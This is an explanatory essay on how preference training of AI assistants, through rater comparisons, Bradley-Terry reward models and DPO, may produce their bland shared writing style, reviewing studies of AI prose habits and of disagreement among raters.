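# Preference aggregation and the bland house style of AI assistants

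## How style comparisons train a voice, and the argument about blandness

Preference aggregation combines many people's preferences into one ranking or decision, as an election does with votes. Companies that build AI assistants do this by showing people two answers to the same request, asking which is better, and training the assistant to produce more answers like the preferred ones. Much of what people compare is style, and they disagree about which styles are better.

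Readers have long complained that AI assistants all write alike. The habits by which they recognise this prose make up its house style. One explanation is that training merges the preferences of people with different tastes, so it settles on prose that few of them object to, and distinctive voices are lost. Whether this is right depends on several separate facts about people, voting rules and training. This section starts with how an assistant acquires a voice.

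### From text predictor to assistant

Suppose a user asks for a short note to a friend, Sam, cancelling tonight's dinner. Here are three ways to write it.

- Voice A, ornate: "Dearest Sam, the evening I had been saving for us has slipped through my fingers, and I am left with two lamb shanks and a heavy heart. Forgive me, and let us steal another night before the month is out."
- Voice B, plain and neutral: "Hi Sam, I'm sorry, but I have to cancel dinner tonight. Something has come up. Could we find another evening next week?"
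- Voice C, blunt and comic: "Sam. Dinner's off. I have the energy of a boiled sock. Next week, my treat, order the expensive fish."

All three do the job. Sam learns that dinner is off and that another evening is possible.

A base model is a language model that has finished pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of documents, but has not yet been trained as an assistant. It continues text, and an answer is only one possible continuation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook by a researcher who has trained many open chat models, gives an example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Llama 3.1 405B Base named George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and a convention on new plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which has had assistant training,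 answered the same prompt in two sentences and stopped.

Supervised fine-tuning makes the first part of that change. Developers collect requests paired with good replies and continue the next-word training on those pairs. The model learns to imitate the replies, so it now answers requests. But the examples don't indicate which of two acceptable replies is better, so developers use comparisons for that.

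### What raters choose, and what the data keep

A fine-tuned model can produce many replies to one request. Developers show a rater two of them and ask the rater to choose. The method works partly because, as Lambert notes, people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one. Because the rater only compares the two replies, the chosen one may still not be good.

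On some interfaces, raters also indicate how strongly they prefer an answer. Anthropic's early work on its assistant Claude used an eight-point scale that ran from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, with no midpoint for ties. But the researchers reduced each judgment to a win or loss before training on it, so a strong preference for an answer counted the same as a slight one.

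Developers then use the choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. The link between that number and the raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It says that the chance of a rater choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores, s(A) and s(B):

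P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and two points about 88%. Only differences count, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. If six raters in ten prefer B to A, and nothing else constrains the scores, the best fit puts B ahead by about 0.41. If nine in ten prefer B, the gap is about 2.2.

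The formula places every answer on one scale for all readers. If B leads A by 0.41 and A leads C by the same amount, the formula fixes the share of raters who prefer B to C at about 69%. Real raters may split differently, because those who enjoy C's jokes may not be the same people who tolerate A's lamb shanks. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work that treats AI training as a voting problem, describes the underlying assumption that raters are interchangeable and that their conflicting choices are noisy readings of a single shared truth.

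When several raters judge the same pair, some developers simplify the data further by keeping only a majority label, the verdict that most raters gave. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent training efforts do this on purpose and treat the split as noise. A six-to-four vote and a nine-to-one vote then both become "B beats A". Without the size of the minority, this label gives no reason for B's lead to stop at 0.41. The reward model fits the label better as B's lead grows, so any limit has to come from other comparisons or from how developers run the training.

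Keeping every individual vote preserves the proportions but not who voted for what, because the standard training record holds only a request, a winning answer and a losing answer. The four people who preferred A in this case might also prefer the ornate version of the next hundred notes. They would then have a minority taste, a stable style preference that fewer than half of the raters share. The pooled data cannot distinguish them from four people who chose A because they weren't paying attention.

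### How scores become a voice

Reinforcement learning puts the scores to work. The model writes several replies to a request, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure changes the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Because the reward model is only a stand-in for human judgment, a model that chases its scores too far can end up with text that scores well and reads badly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for straying. The model's target is

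average score − β × distance from the starting model,

where the distance (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's probabilities for different replies have shifted. The penalty weight, β, sets the strength of the restraint: a smaller value allows a larger move.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), popular since 2023, trains the assistant on the pairs themselves, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the starting model. This is simpler and takes less compute, but DPO still uses the Bradley-Terry formula. Lambert stresses that it fits a reward model implicitly, since the change in a reply's probability serves as its score. An argument about how Bradley-Terry handles disagreement therefore applies to both methods.

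Lambert describes preference training as largely a matter of style and of subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. He compares how two versions of the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 answered the question "What is reinforcement learning from human feedback?" The version trained only with supervised fine-tuning wrote four paragraphs of prose. The version that had also been through DPO gave similar information at greater length, with numbered points, bold labels and separate headings for applications and challenges. One pair of answers is little evidence about assistants in general, but the two versions share a base model, so the difference between them came from later training.

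OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose methods ChatGPT largely followed, used roughly 10,000 examples for fine-tuning, comparisons on 33,000 prompts for the reward model, and another 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. By 2024, Tülu 3 used about a million preference pairs. Leading models in 2026 are also trained at length on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and AI judges now supply many of the comparisons that people once made. Lambert reports that frontier laboratories still regard human preference data as a competitive advantage, though nobody outside them knows the balance between human and AI judgments. Human raters therefore still influence a model's voice, but they are one influence among several, and how much they matter now is uncertain.

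### The argument in four premises

If a large group of raters compared the three notes to Sam, some would love A and find C rude, while others would love C and be unable to finish A. B is a compromise answer, which few raters would rank first and few would strongly dislike. The argument about blandness is that training will favour B.

1. Many disagreements about style are stable differences of taste.
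2. The usual ways of merging those disagreements rank compromise answers above divisive ones.
3. Training turns that ranking into nearly every answer the assistant gives.
4. What results is the house style that people complain about.

Researchers hold this view, and Nathan Lambert, who wrote the textbook, states it most briefly. *Why AI writing is mid*, an essay in his newsletter Interconnects, lists "Aggregate preferences suppress quirks" among the causes of mediocre AI writing. Lambert explains that companies tune their models on many measures for "the average user", and that users probably disagree about what good writing is. This is his judgment as a practitioner, and he gives no measurements to support it. He also names other causes, such as the low priority of style among training goals.

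Lambert also writes in the textbook that assistants tend to be wordy because they learn to match "the average preferences of many data labelers", and the average rater likes a fuller answer. This mechanism differs slightly from the one in the four premises. If most raters like long answers, long answers win because the majority prefers them, without any compromise between factions.

Other writers support the premise about taste. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) separates questions with an independent standard, such as whether a factual claim is accurate, from questions on which reasonable people persistently disagree and nothing settles the matter. Its example of a style question is whether an assistant should sound excited and informal or neutral and formal. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a technical text, similarly distinguishes raters' mistakes from real ambiguity, where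 one user welcomes a detailed answer and another finds it verbose.

The support for premise 2 is more formal. In their survey, Halpern and colleagues connect Bradley-Terry training to the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting method, and report a classic criticism of that method, that broad but lukewarm acceptability "can systematically advantage bland responses over distinctive ones". This is the closest the research literature comes to the argument itself, but it concerns how a rule ranks answers, not how that ranking shapes a model's voice. On the latter, the same survey describes how strong optimization can concentrate a model on a small set of favoured outputs. The web essay *Generative AI mode collapse* goes further and attributes a severe loss of diversity to preference training, after which outputs "start to sound the same".

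Writers still make the complaint in premise 4. Every's *I Tried the AI Model Built to Fix AI Writing* (2026) compares reading AI prose to hearing a cover band that knows every song but has only one arrangement. Read Max's *Will A.I. writing ever be good?*, a reply to Lambert's essay, calls the prose inoffensive and unmemorable and traces it to AI companies' training choices. It also observes that an idiosyncratic voice is likely to be polarizing, a point on which the argument depends. But it attributes the blandness to commercial reasons, saying that too few customers want such a voice to cover the cost of building it. A company could reach that conclusion without using raters' votes.

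Each premise can fail while the others hold. Premise 1 fails if the raters who split over A and B were guessing, or would choose differently tomorrow. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often answer such questions without holding a real preference, and that developers should check whether preferences exist before deciding how to combine them. Their main figures concern judgments of harm, so they do not establish whether the same is true of style.

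Real differences of taste alone would not establish premise 2. If six in ten raters love ornate prose, the ornate answer, A, wins a majority vote against B. A bland answer wins only when tastes are distributed in certain ways and the answers on offer include a suitable compromise.

Premise 3 depends on how strongly developers optimize. With a large penalty weight, an assistant could rank B highest and still write A or C fairly often. It might also write C whenever a user asks for a joke, in which case the blandness would be a default that users can change.

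Premise 4 can be false even if everything before it is true. Note B is plain, with no ornament, little rhythm and nothing memorable. But the habits that Every lists are conspicuous, such as constant groups of three and short closing sentences about how much everything matters. If those habits are what readers mean by the house style, then anyone who argues that the process selects for inoffensive prose has to explain why so many people find the result irritating.

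## What readers mean by the AI house style

People who complain about AI prose mean different things. Some find it bland because it contains nothing objectionable or memorable. Some find it generic because an assistant gives much the same answer whoever asks. Others recognise it by habits that are far more common in it than in human writing. A text can have all of these faults or only one. Note B, the plain message cancelling dinner with Sam, is bland, but nobody would identify it as AI prose because thousands of people have sent something like it. If an assistant put the boiled sock from Note C into every cancellation, the notes would be generic and soon recognisable, but not bland.

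The aggregation argument is that compromise answers win, so it predicts blandness most directly. It may also predict repetition and conspicuous habits, depending on what researchers find when they measure them.

### Bland prose

Blandness is hard to measure because it is mostly the absence of other qualities, so researchers have looked for signs of a person behind the text, such as a first-person voice, emotion or moral doubt. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compares essays that people wrote themselves with essays written with a language model. Pronouns were half as common in the AI essays, which made impersonal arguments where people had drawn on their own experience. Even when the models made only minimal edits to existing essays, they cut pronouns by 31–56%. People revising their own drafts typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%.

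Studies of fiction and emotion have similar findings, with some variation between models. *LLM style*, an annotated bibliography kept by the statistician Alex Reinhart, describes a 2026 comparison of long stories by people and by AI models. The AI stories over-explained their themes, had tidy, single-strand plots, and made their protagonists' actions less morally ambiguous. Another study in the bibliography found that GPT-5 flattened the emotions in its texts, while the older GPT-4o expressed more approval and admiration than human writers did.

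All this fits the complaint that AI prose is impersonal and safe. But the AI essays also contained a third more adjectives than the human ones, and minimal edits raised the number by 40–87%. This prose lacks personality, like note B, but has some of note A's ornament. So note B, which the aggregation argument treats as the winner, only partly matches what assistants write.

### The same answer for everyone

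*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), a large study of this repetition, tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations, such as writing a motto or a metaphor, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. Software then turned every answer into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content had similar lists, and scored each pair of lists for similarity. A score of 1 means the lists match completely.

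When one model answered the same request several times, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family produced an identical motto for a page about success and wealth, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o shared several phrases in their advertisements for a phone case.

These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar answers to the same request would be anyway. Jiang and colleagues report that random pairs of answers score between 0.1 and 0.2, but they note that this isn't a matched baseline because most random pairs answer different requests. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) built a stricter comparison from the same models' answers. They used pairs that answered the same request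 with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Those pairs had a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20–32% scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much less than the first comparison suggested.

Schaeffer and colleagues also counted what the models compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers from 15 recent models, and in 90.2% of the answers they re-examined from the original study. Those rates are strikingly high, but people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and neither team established how often people would do so if given the same request. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to measure this in a small pilot, but set it aside because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

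Poetry shows more clearly how much variety the models leave unused. Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, had 16 models write more than 1.1 million poems in 15 forms on 248 topics. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. Ministral models opened 16.8% of theirs with "in twilight's hush". The most common 1% of each model's distinct content words made up 46–62% of all content-word uses in its poems, compared with about 25% in a collection of published human poems. The human figure is only a rough guide, because the collection is small and its authors are unusually skilled.

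Yet even the model with the smallest range of rhymes used 3,794 different words in rhyming positions, so the models could produce far more variety than they usually did. When Schaeffer and colleagues used a plain request, the most common idea accounted for 48% of the answers they could classify. That share fell to about 35% when they asked for something startling or told the model to avoid the obvious choice. At least some of the sameness is therefore a default that users can change by rewording their requests.

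### Habits above the human rate

The most detailed measurements of recognisable habits come from *Do LLMs write like humans?* by Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. The researchers gave models about 500 words from each of thousands of human texts, including news, fiction, academic papers and television scripts, and asked for the next 500 words in the same style. They then compared each continuation with what the human author had written, counting 66 features of grammar and rhetoric.

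GPT-4o used present participial clauses, such as "leaning on his agility", at 5.3 times the human rate. It used nominalizations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") at 2.1 times the human rate. "Tapestry" appeared in 23% of its outputs, across genres where people hardly ever use the word. But GPT-4o used passive verbs with no stated agent about half as often as people did, and models trained as assistants used some obscenities less than a hundredth as often as people did.

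Meta released Llama 3 both as a base model and as an assistant, so Reinhart and colleagues could compare the two. The base models used most features at close to human rates. The assistant versions moved away from those rates, towards the dense, noun-heavy style of GPT-4o. Larger models wrote no more like people than smaller ones did. This is good evidence that much of the style arises after pretraining, as it would if preference aggregation caused it. But assistant training includes both imitating example replies and learning from comparisons between replies, and Reinhart and colleagues could not tell which was responsible because companies publish too little about that training.

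Assistants share a house style, but each family of models has its own variation on it. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows Large Language Models Have Distinctive Styles* reports that researchers could identify which model had written a text from its word choices with 97% accuracy. In the poetry study, Google's Gemma 3 models used "plea" in 26–53% of their poems, while no other model used it in more than 2%.

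The habit readers now mention most is the corrective contrast, which rejects one description to offer a grander one. Boggia (2026), in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, gives the example "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation". He counted such contrasts in texts by three Claude models and in human texts from seven genres. In speeches, the models used 33.5 per 10,000 words and people used 14.9. In informal answers to questions, the models used fewer than people, 1.3 compared with 8.2. The other five genres, including journalism and argumentative essays, showed no significant difference. The samples were small, the human speeches were mostly from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and neither gap would remain significant after a strict correction for testing seven genres. The results are a reason not to assume that models overuse a habit in every genre.

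Two larger counts show a clearer excess. In Mandarin, *Not X, but When* (2026) found that five models used the construction 2.5–9.2 times as often as people did. People's contrasts were also more useful, in that about 64% of the human examples rejected an idea the context had given some reason to consider, compared with 46% of the models' examples. However, there were only 33 human examples.

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) counts uses of "rather than" in English-language research papers about language technology. The rate rose from 0.13 per 1,000 words in 2019 to 0.99 in 2026. When the researchers asked GPT-6-sol to write papers from only the titles and abstracts of real ones, it used the phrase about twice per 1,000 words. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 also used it in nearly every paper, at a rate close to that of the real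 2026 papers. The researchers began the study partly because the phrase had come to annoy them and their colleagues when they reviewed papers, so the complaint about assistants was still current in autumn 2026.

The habits have changed, though. GPT-4o often used participial clauses and the word "tapestry", but it used "rather than" no more often than human writers did in 2019.

### What happens to people's own writing

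Assistants also edit text that people have written, so researchers can see how the style changes it. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues analysed more than 880,000 texts in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), a study published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. They measured how much the complexity of writing varied between texts each month in Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts. This variation declined in all three after ChatGPT's release.

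The timing alone does not prove that AI caused the decline. Variation among the abstracts was already falling before ChatGPT. The researchers therefore tested whether changes in AI use predicted later changes in variation. They did for Reddit and the abstracts, but the result for local news was not significant.

Firmer evidence comes from a controlled test in which researchers asked three models to polish or rephrase 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. The meaning stayed almost intact, but variation in complexity usually fell, by 21–50% where the reduction was significant. Variation rose in one case, when Llama 3 was asked to correct the abstracts' syntax and grammar.

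In a further test, the researchers used texts by people whose age, politics, personality and other traits they knew. They trained software to guess these traits from the original writing, then ran it on AI rewrites. Its accuracy score fell by about six points out of 100, though it generally stayed above chance. The rewriting made the texts more alike and also moved them towards a particular kind of writer, as the software more often guessed that the writer was older, male or a Democrat.

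### Why an average should be hard to notice

Simply averaging human prose would not explain these results, because averaging can reduce variety but cannot produce a rate above the highest rate that went into it. Suppose half of all writers use one participial clause per page and the other half use three, for an average of two. Someone who wrote exactly two on every page might seem monotonous over a whole book, but no single page would look odd. A model that uses participial clauses at five times the average would put ten on a page, more than either group of writers does.

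Boggia's figures also conflict with the idea that models average across genres. The human genres in his study ranged from 1.2 corrective contrasts per 10,000 words in encyclopedia articles to 17.2 in argumentative essays. The models' speeches contained more than twice as many contrasts as human speeches, whereas averaging would have produced fewer.

One reply to the argument about aggregation is that people do not always write what they like to read, so averaging their preferences can produce prose that is nothing like average human prose. A rater might enjoy a neat contrast without ever writing one. If slightly more than half of raters prefer the answer that contains it, the reward model learns to give contrasts a small bonus. Training can then reinforce contrasts until they are far more common than in human writing.

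But the reply changes the argument. If most raters like a feature a little, it wins without any compromise between factions, which is how Lambert explains long answers. None of these measurements supports the original argument by showing that contrasts and participial clauses are what remains when raters' opposing tastes cancel out.

Zamaraeva and colleagues suggest why supposedly inoffensive prose irritates so many readers. When a rater compares two answers, a contrast may make one seem more careful or honest. The rater never sees forty such contrasts in one document, so the comparison "cannot register its cost across a text". In support of this, they found that raters in open preference datasets tended to favour answers with such contrasts, as did open reward models. The evidence is mixed, however, because preference training did not raise the rate of "rather than" in the small version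 of Tülu 3 that they followed through each stage of training.

### Is the prose only too common?

In July 2026, the writer Dean Ball and an OpenAI employee who posts as roon offered a simpler explanation for the irritation. They argued that AI prose is adequate but grates because people read it so often. Any writer's habits might become unbearable if that writer produced much of what everyone read.

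People encounter it often. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), the marketing agency Graphite estimates that about half of online news articles, blog posts and listicles are mainly AI-generated, and that the share has stayed near that level for more than a year. Experience also seems to affect whether people notice. Wikipedia's page on signs of AI writing cites one study in which heavy users of language models identified AI articles about 90% of the time, and another in which people did no better than chance. The exposure view predicts this pattern, though the studies differed in more than their participants.

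In the annoyance study, two of Zamaraeva's team, both experienced reviewers, read 1,000 passages containing "rather than" without knowing which papers they came from, and marked the uses that annoyed them. They marked almost none of the 2019 uses and about one in ten of the 2026 uses. If they had simply grown sick of the phrase, it should have annoyed them in papers from any year, so something about how it was used also bothered them. The uses they marked tended to reject the alternative more harshly, and more often drew a contrast with a position that no competent researcher would hold.

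The test may have been biased, because both readers had written the study and expected newer uses to annoy them more, and the subject of a passage could have hinted at its date. Exposure may also explain some of the annoyance. The readers accepted about nine in ten of the 2026 uses and seldom agreed on which ones were annoying, but the phrase was so frequent that about half of the 2026 papers contained at least one use that annoyed a given reader.

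The claim that the prose is adequate is also open to doubt. *LLM style* describes a study of reading difficulty which found that AI texts contain more unusual word sequences than human texts, and that most models also stack more nouns together and put grammatically linked words further apart. Such sentences can be hard to read for someone new to AI prose.

A more basic limit of the exposure view is that it helps explain why a repeated habit becomes annoying, but not why the habit is repeated. Before 2022, people read a great deal of human writing without tiring of a single shared style, because writers' styles varied. Readers can only tire of AI prose in this way if much of it is alike. Exposure also cannot explain the rates that Reinhart and colleagues measured, which don't depend on whether anyone has read the texts.

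### One rater with strong tastes

A hypothetical company employs a single rater, who adores note C. She compares thousands of pairs of answers and always chooses the one with the absurd domestic simile. Her choices never conflict, so majority vote and Bradley-Terry both reproduce her ranking. The company trains its assistant on her choices with a small penalty weight.

The assistant now writes that Sam's friend has "the energy of a boiled sock", that someone asking a landlord about the heating has "the patience of a damp flannel", and that a student requesting an extension has "the focus of a warm spoon". Each joke might work once, but across a million users the assistant becomes both generic and instantly recognisable, and people soon complain about it. The rater might be as tired of the similes as anyone, but she only compared two answers at a time, so she had no way to object to the repetition.

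This case involves only one rater, so merging preferences cannot be necessary for sameness or conspicuous habits. Strong optimization towards one target is enough to produce both. The single rater would not produce blandness, though, so that is the trait left for aggregation to explain.

Preference aggregation may also help explain why different companies' assistants write alike. If each company relied on one eccentric rater, one assistant might be comic, another ornate and a third severe. Real assistants differ in style, but much less than that, as their shared habit of writing about rivers and light suggests. The average tastes of large groups are probably more similar than the tastes of individuals, so training on large groups of raters would tend to make companies' assistants more alike. But so would training on the same data or on each other's outputs, and Jiang and colleagues mention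 both possibilities.

Any explanation of the house style must account for both why answers to so many different requests resemble each other and why they share these particular habits. A cause that explains only the resemblance would apply equally well to an assistant whose answers were all comic. Preference aggregation can explain the habits too only if raters' comparisons reflect real, conflicting tastes and the method of combining them favours this kind of prose over the alternatives.

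## Taste, error and indifference in split style judgments

The argument about blandness starts from the premise that many disagreements about style are stable differences of taste. The evidence for this has to come from split judgments, where raters disagree about which of two answers is better. Suppose 100 raters compare the ornate note to Sam with the plain one, and each note gets 50 votes. There are at least four possible explanations for this split.

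- Raters were careless. They skimmed the notes or clicked at random, and would have agreed if they had read properly.
- The request was unclear. It did not explain who Sam is, so some raters imagined a partner and others a colleague. They might all agree about which note suits which reader.
- Raters barely cared. They thought both notes were fine and picked one because they had to.
- Tastes were opposed. Half the raters love the lamb shanks, half can't stand them, and all of them would vote the same way next week.

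The same split vote can arise in four ways. If raters were careless, more careful raters would fix the problem. If the request was unclear, a question to the user would clear it up. If raters barely care which note they get, either will do. But if their tastes are opposed, any single answer disappoints many readers, and only this case supports the premise.

### What raters disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct study of these splits. The researchers obtained the individual votes behind two public datasets whose makers had previously released only combined verdicts. In MultiPref, four raters judged each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. They could call a tie or rate one answer slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five raters scored the helpfulness of both answers in each pair from 1 to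 5. Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point gap as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one. HelpSteer2's makers had left the pairs with the most disagreement out of their original release.

Raters' preferences diverged in about 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. These figures leave out much of the near-indifference because they exclude pairs on which every rater either saw a tie or had only a slight preference. But they still include pairs on which one rater strongly preferred one answer and another slightly preferred the other. Strong preferences on both sides were rarer, occurring in 74 of the 500 MultiPref pairs that the researchers set aside for testing and in 69 of 576 from HelpSteer2.

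To find out why raters disagreed, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes. The most common was length, with raters wanting different amounts of detail in 38% of the MultiPref pairs and 44% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. In one case, raters had to choose between a 356-word and a 53-word answer to a user who asked whether gold or silver makes a better gift. Format, such as the use of lists and headings, contributed to 20% and 32% of disagreements respectively, and aesthetic taste to 14% and 22%. In one disagreement over taste, raters compared two recipes for refried beans written in the style of "Jabberwocky".

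Unclear requests contributed to 20% and 22% of the disagreements. For example, when a user told the model to pretend to be a database server, one answer described the server's virtues and the other displayed a command prompt. Errors in the answers, which some raters missed or minded less than others, contributed to 14% and 24%. Most of the remaining causes concerned refusals and the technical level of the answer. One disagreement could have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

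Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than mistakes. Their evidence that mistakes are a minor cause is stronger than their evidence that these tastes last. They collected no new votes, so they could not check whether a rater who chose the 53-word answer would choose it again. A rater might prefer the short answer only when in a hurry.

The coding is also imprecise. Three of the researchers labelled another 50 pairs from each dataset, and their agreement was moderate, at 0.59 and 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The measure is strict because it counts only identical lists of causes as agreement. The samples were also small. Even with 100 pairs, sampling error alone means a result of 14% is compatible with a true figure from about 8% to 22%.

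For the argument about blandness, the figure for aesthetic taste matters most because it comes closest to measuring disagreement about voice. It is only about 5% of all pairs in each dataset, including those on which raters agreed. Disagreements about length affect roughly 15% of MultiPref pairs and 11% of HelpSteer2 pairs, so there is better evidence of a suppressed minority taste for short answers than for ornate or comic ones. But the figure for aesthetic taste may be low because raters saw few answers with a distinctive voice. Many requests leave no room for one, and all the MultiPref answers came from just six models.

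### How reward models score a divisive pair

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether a reward model's predictions reflect these disagreements. They trained Bradley-Terry models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open assistant, with one version trained on majority labels and the other on every individual vote. They gave each model pairs it had not seen and recorded the win probability it assigned to the answer it scored higher. When votes are evenly split, this probability should be near 50%.

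| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, every vote | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, every vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rater rejected the majority's choice | 78.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 71.8% |
| Most raters called a tie | 66.3% | 58.0% | 67.3% | 63.1% |
| Preferences diverged | 79.8% | 66.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| Strong preferences on both sides | 82.0% | 69.0% | 73.1% | 69.4% |

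The MultiPref model trained on majority labels was slightly more confident about divisive pairs than about agreed ones. Training on every vote made it less confident about all kinds of pairs, so its confidence was still similar for divisive and agreed pairs. In HelpSteer2, the models were less confident about divisive pairs, but by at most four percentage points. Some groups contain only about 70 pairs, so the small differences between rows may be due to chance.

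It is surprising that the models trained on every vote failed, because Bradley-Terry can reproduce an even split on a single pair by giving both answers the same score. But the models had not seen these pairs before and had to predict the votes from the text. If longer answers usually win, a model may confidently favour the longer answer even when the raters of that pair are divided. A single score also cannot show that some people love an answer and others hate it. When the researchers used the closeness of two scores to pick out divisive pairs, the Bradley-Terry models did slightly worse than chance. Models that predict a range of scores for each answer did better.

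The AI judge that Zhang and colleagues tested had the same weakness. It named a winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs that divided annotators and 73.1% of those they agreed on. When requests were unclear, an AI judge gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to answers that covered several interpretations and 6.94 to answers that asked the user what they meant. Training on such scores could teach an assistant to write cautious answers that cover everything, even if every user had the same taste.

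### What one vote per rater leaves out

If each rater votes only once, a developer cannot tell whether a split reflects opposed tastes, however many raters vote. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) give a short proof in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. The proof works as follows for ornament.

Let b be how much a rater likes ornament, and d be how much more ornate one note is than the other. For that rater, the score difference in the Bradley-Terry formula is b × d.

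Suppose half the raters have b = 3 and the other half have b = −3. If d is 1, the first group chooses the ornate note about 95% of the time and the second about 5%, for an average of exactly 50%. If d is 2, the figures are 99.8% and 0.2%, and the average is still 50%. The average is 50% for every pair because the two groups' preferences are equal and opposite. Raters with b = 0, who don't care about ornament, also produce 50% for every pair. The developer would therefore see the same votes from a strongly divided population as from an indifferent one.

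Uneven votes are ambiguous too. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) works out exactly which populations could produce a given result. If 70% of votes go to the plain note, perhaps 70% of people firmly prefer it and 30% firmly prefer the ornate one. Or everyone may lean towards the plain note and choose it seven times in ten. Or 40% may prefer the plain note while the other 60% have no preference and split evenly when forced to choose.

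Asking the same people again helps to separate these cases. Saravanan and colleagues measure lasting disagreement with a quantity τ, which is 0 when everyone has the same leanings and 1 when two equal camps always oppose each other. They prove that

(disagreement between two different raters) − (disagreement between one rater's two votes) = τ / 2.

If 100 people toss coins, two different people disagree half the time, and so do one person's two votes. The difference is 0, so τ is 0. If the raters form two equal camps with firm tastes, different people still disagree half the time but nobody contradicts themselves, so τ is 1. This assumes that raters don't repeat their first vote just because they remember it. Those who do will seem to have firmer tastes than they have.

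Repeat votes still cannot separate carelessness from indifference, because someone with no preference may also choose differently each time. Separating them requires a "no preference" option. Lasting disagreement can also come from misunderstanding rather than taste. A rater who always mistakes Sam for a colleague, for example, will vote consistently.

The second comparison can also involve a different pair, which shows whether a taste carries over from one request to another. Suppose each rater chooses between an ornate and a plain note to Sam, then between an ornate and a plain letter to a landlord, with d = 1 both times. About 91% of raters in the divided population choose the same style twice, compared with 50% in the indifferent one. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, prove much more generally that one comparison per rater reveals the population's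 average taste but not how far people differ from it, while two can reveal the whole distribution of tastes.

Their proof assumes that a rater's liking for an answer is a weighted sum of features the developer can measure, and that the developer can produce pairs of answers that differ in any combination of those features. It also requires many raters and a record of which two votes came from the same person. A joke that is funny only the first time would violate the first assumption, because its appeal depends on what the rater has already read.

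Other kinds of question can replace the second comparison. Ge and colleagues show that one vote is enough if raters report only strong preferences and all mean the same thing by "strong". Chidambaram and colleagues show that a single choice among three answers also works if the answers are varied enough.

A three-way choice is especially useful for finding compromise answers, because two-way votes can hide the fact that an answer is almost nobody's favourite. If the ornate note is at 1 on the scale of ornament, the plain note at 0 and the blunt note at −1, the plain note ties with each of the others in a two-way vote in the divided population. But when raters choose among all three, only about 5% pick the plain note first, while about 48% pick each of the others. In an indifferent population, each note would get a third of first choices.

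Developers could also record how long each choice takes, since people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) shows how these times can help recover the average preference of a mixed group without identifying anyone. Standard datasets for training assistants don't yet include response times.

### Would the same rater choose again?

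Few researchers have asked raters to judge the same pair of answers twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about a user, brought ten participants back after three days to repeat their judgments without seeing their earlier votes. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. Ignoring ties, this is the rate we would expect if each person chose their usual favourite four times in five. Choices that participants had first marked "slightly better" were less consistent, so the researchers left them out of a later test.

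A rate of 68% alone doesn't show how much of the disagreement between people is lasting. If different participants had agreed on 50% of the same pairs, τ would be 0.36, a substantial difference in taste, but it would be zero if they had also agreed on 68%. The test was small and was about memory rather than prose style, so its main lesson for style is that one vote is an unreliable record of what a person likes, especially when the preference is slight.

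Removing a few bad raters may not eliminate the noise in style judgments. Ghafouri and colleagues measured how consistently people judged harm across similar cases. Most people were more consistent than chance, but consistency varied gradually, with no clear division between reliable and unreliable people. If style judgments follow the same pattern, most raters' votes mix real taste with noise.

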